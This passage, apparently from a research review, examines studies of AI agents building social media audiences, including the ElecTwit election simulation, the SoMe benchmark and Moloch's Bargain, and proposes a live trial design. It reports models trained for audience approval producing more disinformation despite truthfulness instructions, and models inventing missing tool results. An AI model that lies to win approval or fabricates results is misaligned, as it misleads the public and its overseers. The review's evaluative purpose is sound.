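The second bracket removes whatever affected everyone, such as a popular news story. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the replies, and they did follow similar paths beforehand.

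The real estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.16 extra posts a day, compared with an average of 0.29, and the effect faded after about two weeks. The effect was larger among loyal followers, and when replies were rare and relevant and sounded like the influencer. Among influencers who switched the agent on in early 2025, the gain was only about 0.02 posts a day. Some novelty may have worn off by then, or their followers may have been less active to begin with.

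Both studies are evidence that people will respond to an openly artificial account. But in the first, users had invited the bot, and in the second, a human celebrity had already attracted the audience. Neither study included an agent that started with no followers or could measure how many people saw each post. Weibo could have answered both questions by randomly choosing which comments got a reply and sharing its reach figures.

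### Simulated followers

A simulation avoids the public altogether, and it can rerun history as often as anyone likes. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide how the simulated people behave. Jin and Guo (2024), in *Synthetic Social Media Influence Experimentation*, trained an agent to gain followers in a network of 20 accounts that GPT-3.5 ran. The accounts argued about drugs or a society without gender, and the software scored each post's opinion as

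opinion = P_con / (P_pro + P_con).

P_pro is the model's perplexity for the fixed sentence "Society without gender is a really good idea", and P_con is its perplexity for the same sentence with "bad" in place of "good". The less likely a sentence is as a continuation of the post, the higher its perplexity. If P_con is 30 and P_pro is 20, the opinion is 0.6, which Jin and Guo classed as "pro" on a five-step scale.

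The agent started with no followers. At each step, it chose one of five classes of argument, and the software posted a random human-written argument from that class. Two accounts that stayed in the same class for several steps had an 80% chance of following each other. Over 500 rounds of practice, the agent learned to raise its following from 1 to 2 or 3.

This is a sensible demonstration that a program can learn which opinions win followers in an environment where a rule awards followers for agreement. It can't show whether real people follow those who agree with them, because that behavior was built into the rule. The rule left out wit, timing and reputation, so they had no effect on the result. Jin and Guo acknowledge that a rule-based environment can't fully reproduce real social media.

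*ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) let language models decide how to react. Sixteen AI voters and two AI candidates posted on an imitation of X, and the voters chose a winner. In six elections with the same voters, Gemini 2.5 Flash won all four it entered, GPT-4.1 mini won two of four and Claude 3.5 Haiku lost all four. A candidate with even odds would win all four about 6% of the time. When Bao changed the voters' backgrounds and ran Gemini against GPT six times, each won twice and two elections were ties, so the first ranking may have been luck.

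The voters also behaved strangely. Bao gave each one political views and personality traits, but it remained unclear whether these affected their votes. In some runs the voters became obsessed with "ink", apparently meaning signed promises, and rallied around the slogan "no ink, no vote". Real crowds also have odd fashions, but a candidate who won these voters over by promising ink would have learned nothing about people. All the voters also saw the same feed, which removed the competition for attention that makes real audiences hard to win.

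### A benchmark with no audience

Xue, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SoMe*, went the other way and used real data without any reactions. Their benchmark contains more than 9 million posts and 17,869 questions in eight tasks. Agents have to

- detect events as they happen
- summarise an event as posts come in
- spot misinformation
- predict whether a user will interact with a post
- predict the user's emotions
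- predict the user's comments
- recommend posts
- answer questions about posts and users.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the 13 models, averaging 54.33 out of 100. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the score is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

Some of these skills would help an agent find an audience. For example, an agent that can predict which posts a user will interact with could apply that skill to its own drafts. But the correct answers come from people's past reactions to others' posts, and no task requires the agent to attract anyone. A high score would therefore be weak evidence that an agent can build a following. A low score would be slightly better evidence that it can't do so through careful analysis, but the 2011 socialbots gained followers even though they would have scored close to zero.

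The benchmark is more useful for finding faults before a live trial. When Xue and colleagues made the tools return errors, six models invented the missing results in 6% to 14% of cases. An agent that did this with its follower statistics would learn from made-up numbers, much like the AI Village agents that misread their own sales.

### What training for approval does

Researchers can also use simulated audiences to train an agent. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about the news. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters, who compared two versions of each text, gave their thoughts and picked one. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the audience's thoughts.

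They used GPT-4o to check the texts for harmful content before and after training. These are the results for social media posts with the second method.

| Model | Wins against its untrained version | Disinformation before | Disinformation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou report a 188.6% increase in disinformation for Qwen, which amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred. They checked both models for several kinds of harm, including misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric. Most of the changes were small, but nine of the ten combinations of model and harm got worse, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation, which fell.

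El and Zou checked one of their simulated results against people. They showed participants pairs of sales pitches from Llama, one written before the model was trained and one after, and people preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated audience had preferred it 55.9% of the time. The human figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the close match is partly luck, but it is the best evidence among these simulations that artificial audiences can predict a human choice. The choice was easy to simulate, though, because participants could not ignore the pitches or see what others had picked.

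A live trial should count false claims as well as followers, and an agent that wins by inventing facts should score lower than one that wins without doing so. A harness that shows an agent its statistics every hour and tells it to repeat what works puts pressure on it to make false claims, even without any training. The organisers could run the development period on a simulated audience first, so that if an agent learns to lie, it does so before it posts to the public.

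Researchers could also use the trial to test how well simulations predict live results. Before the trial starts, they would run all four arms in a simulated network and publish a sealed prediction, such as that agents will get three times as many followers as scripts. If the live ratio was close to three, and later trials agreed, developers could screen new models in simulation and save live trials for the ones that did well. If the live ratio was close to one, the simulated users would have followed agents too readily.
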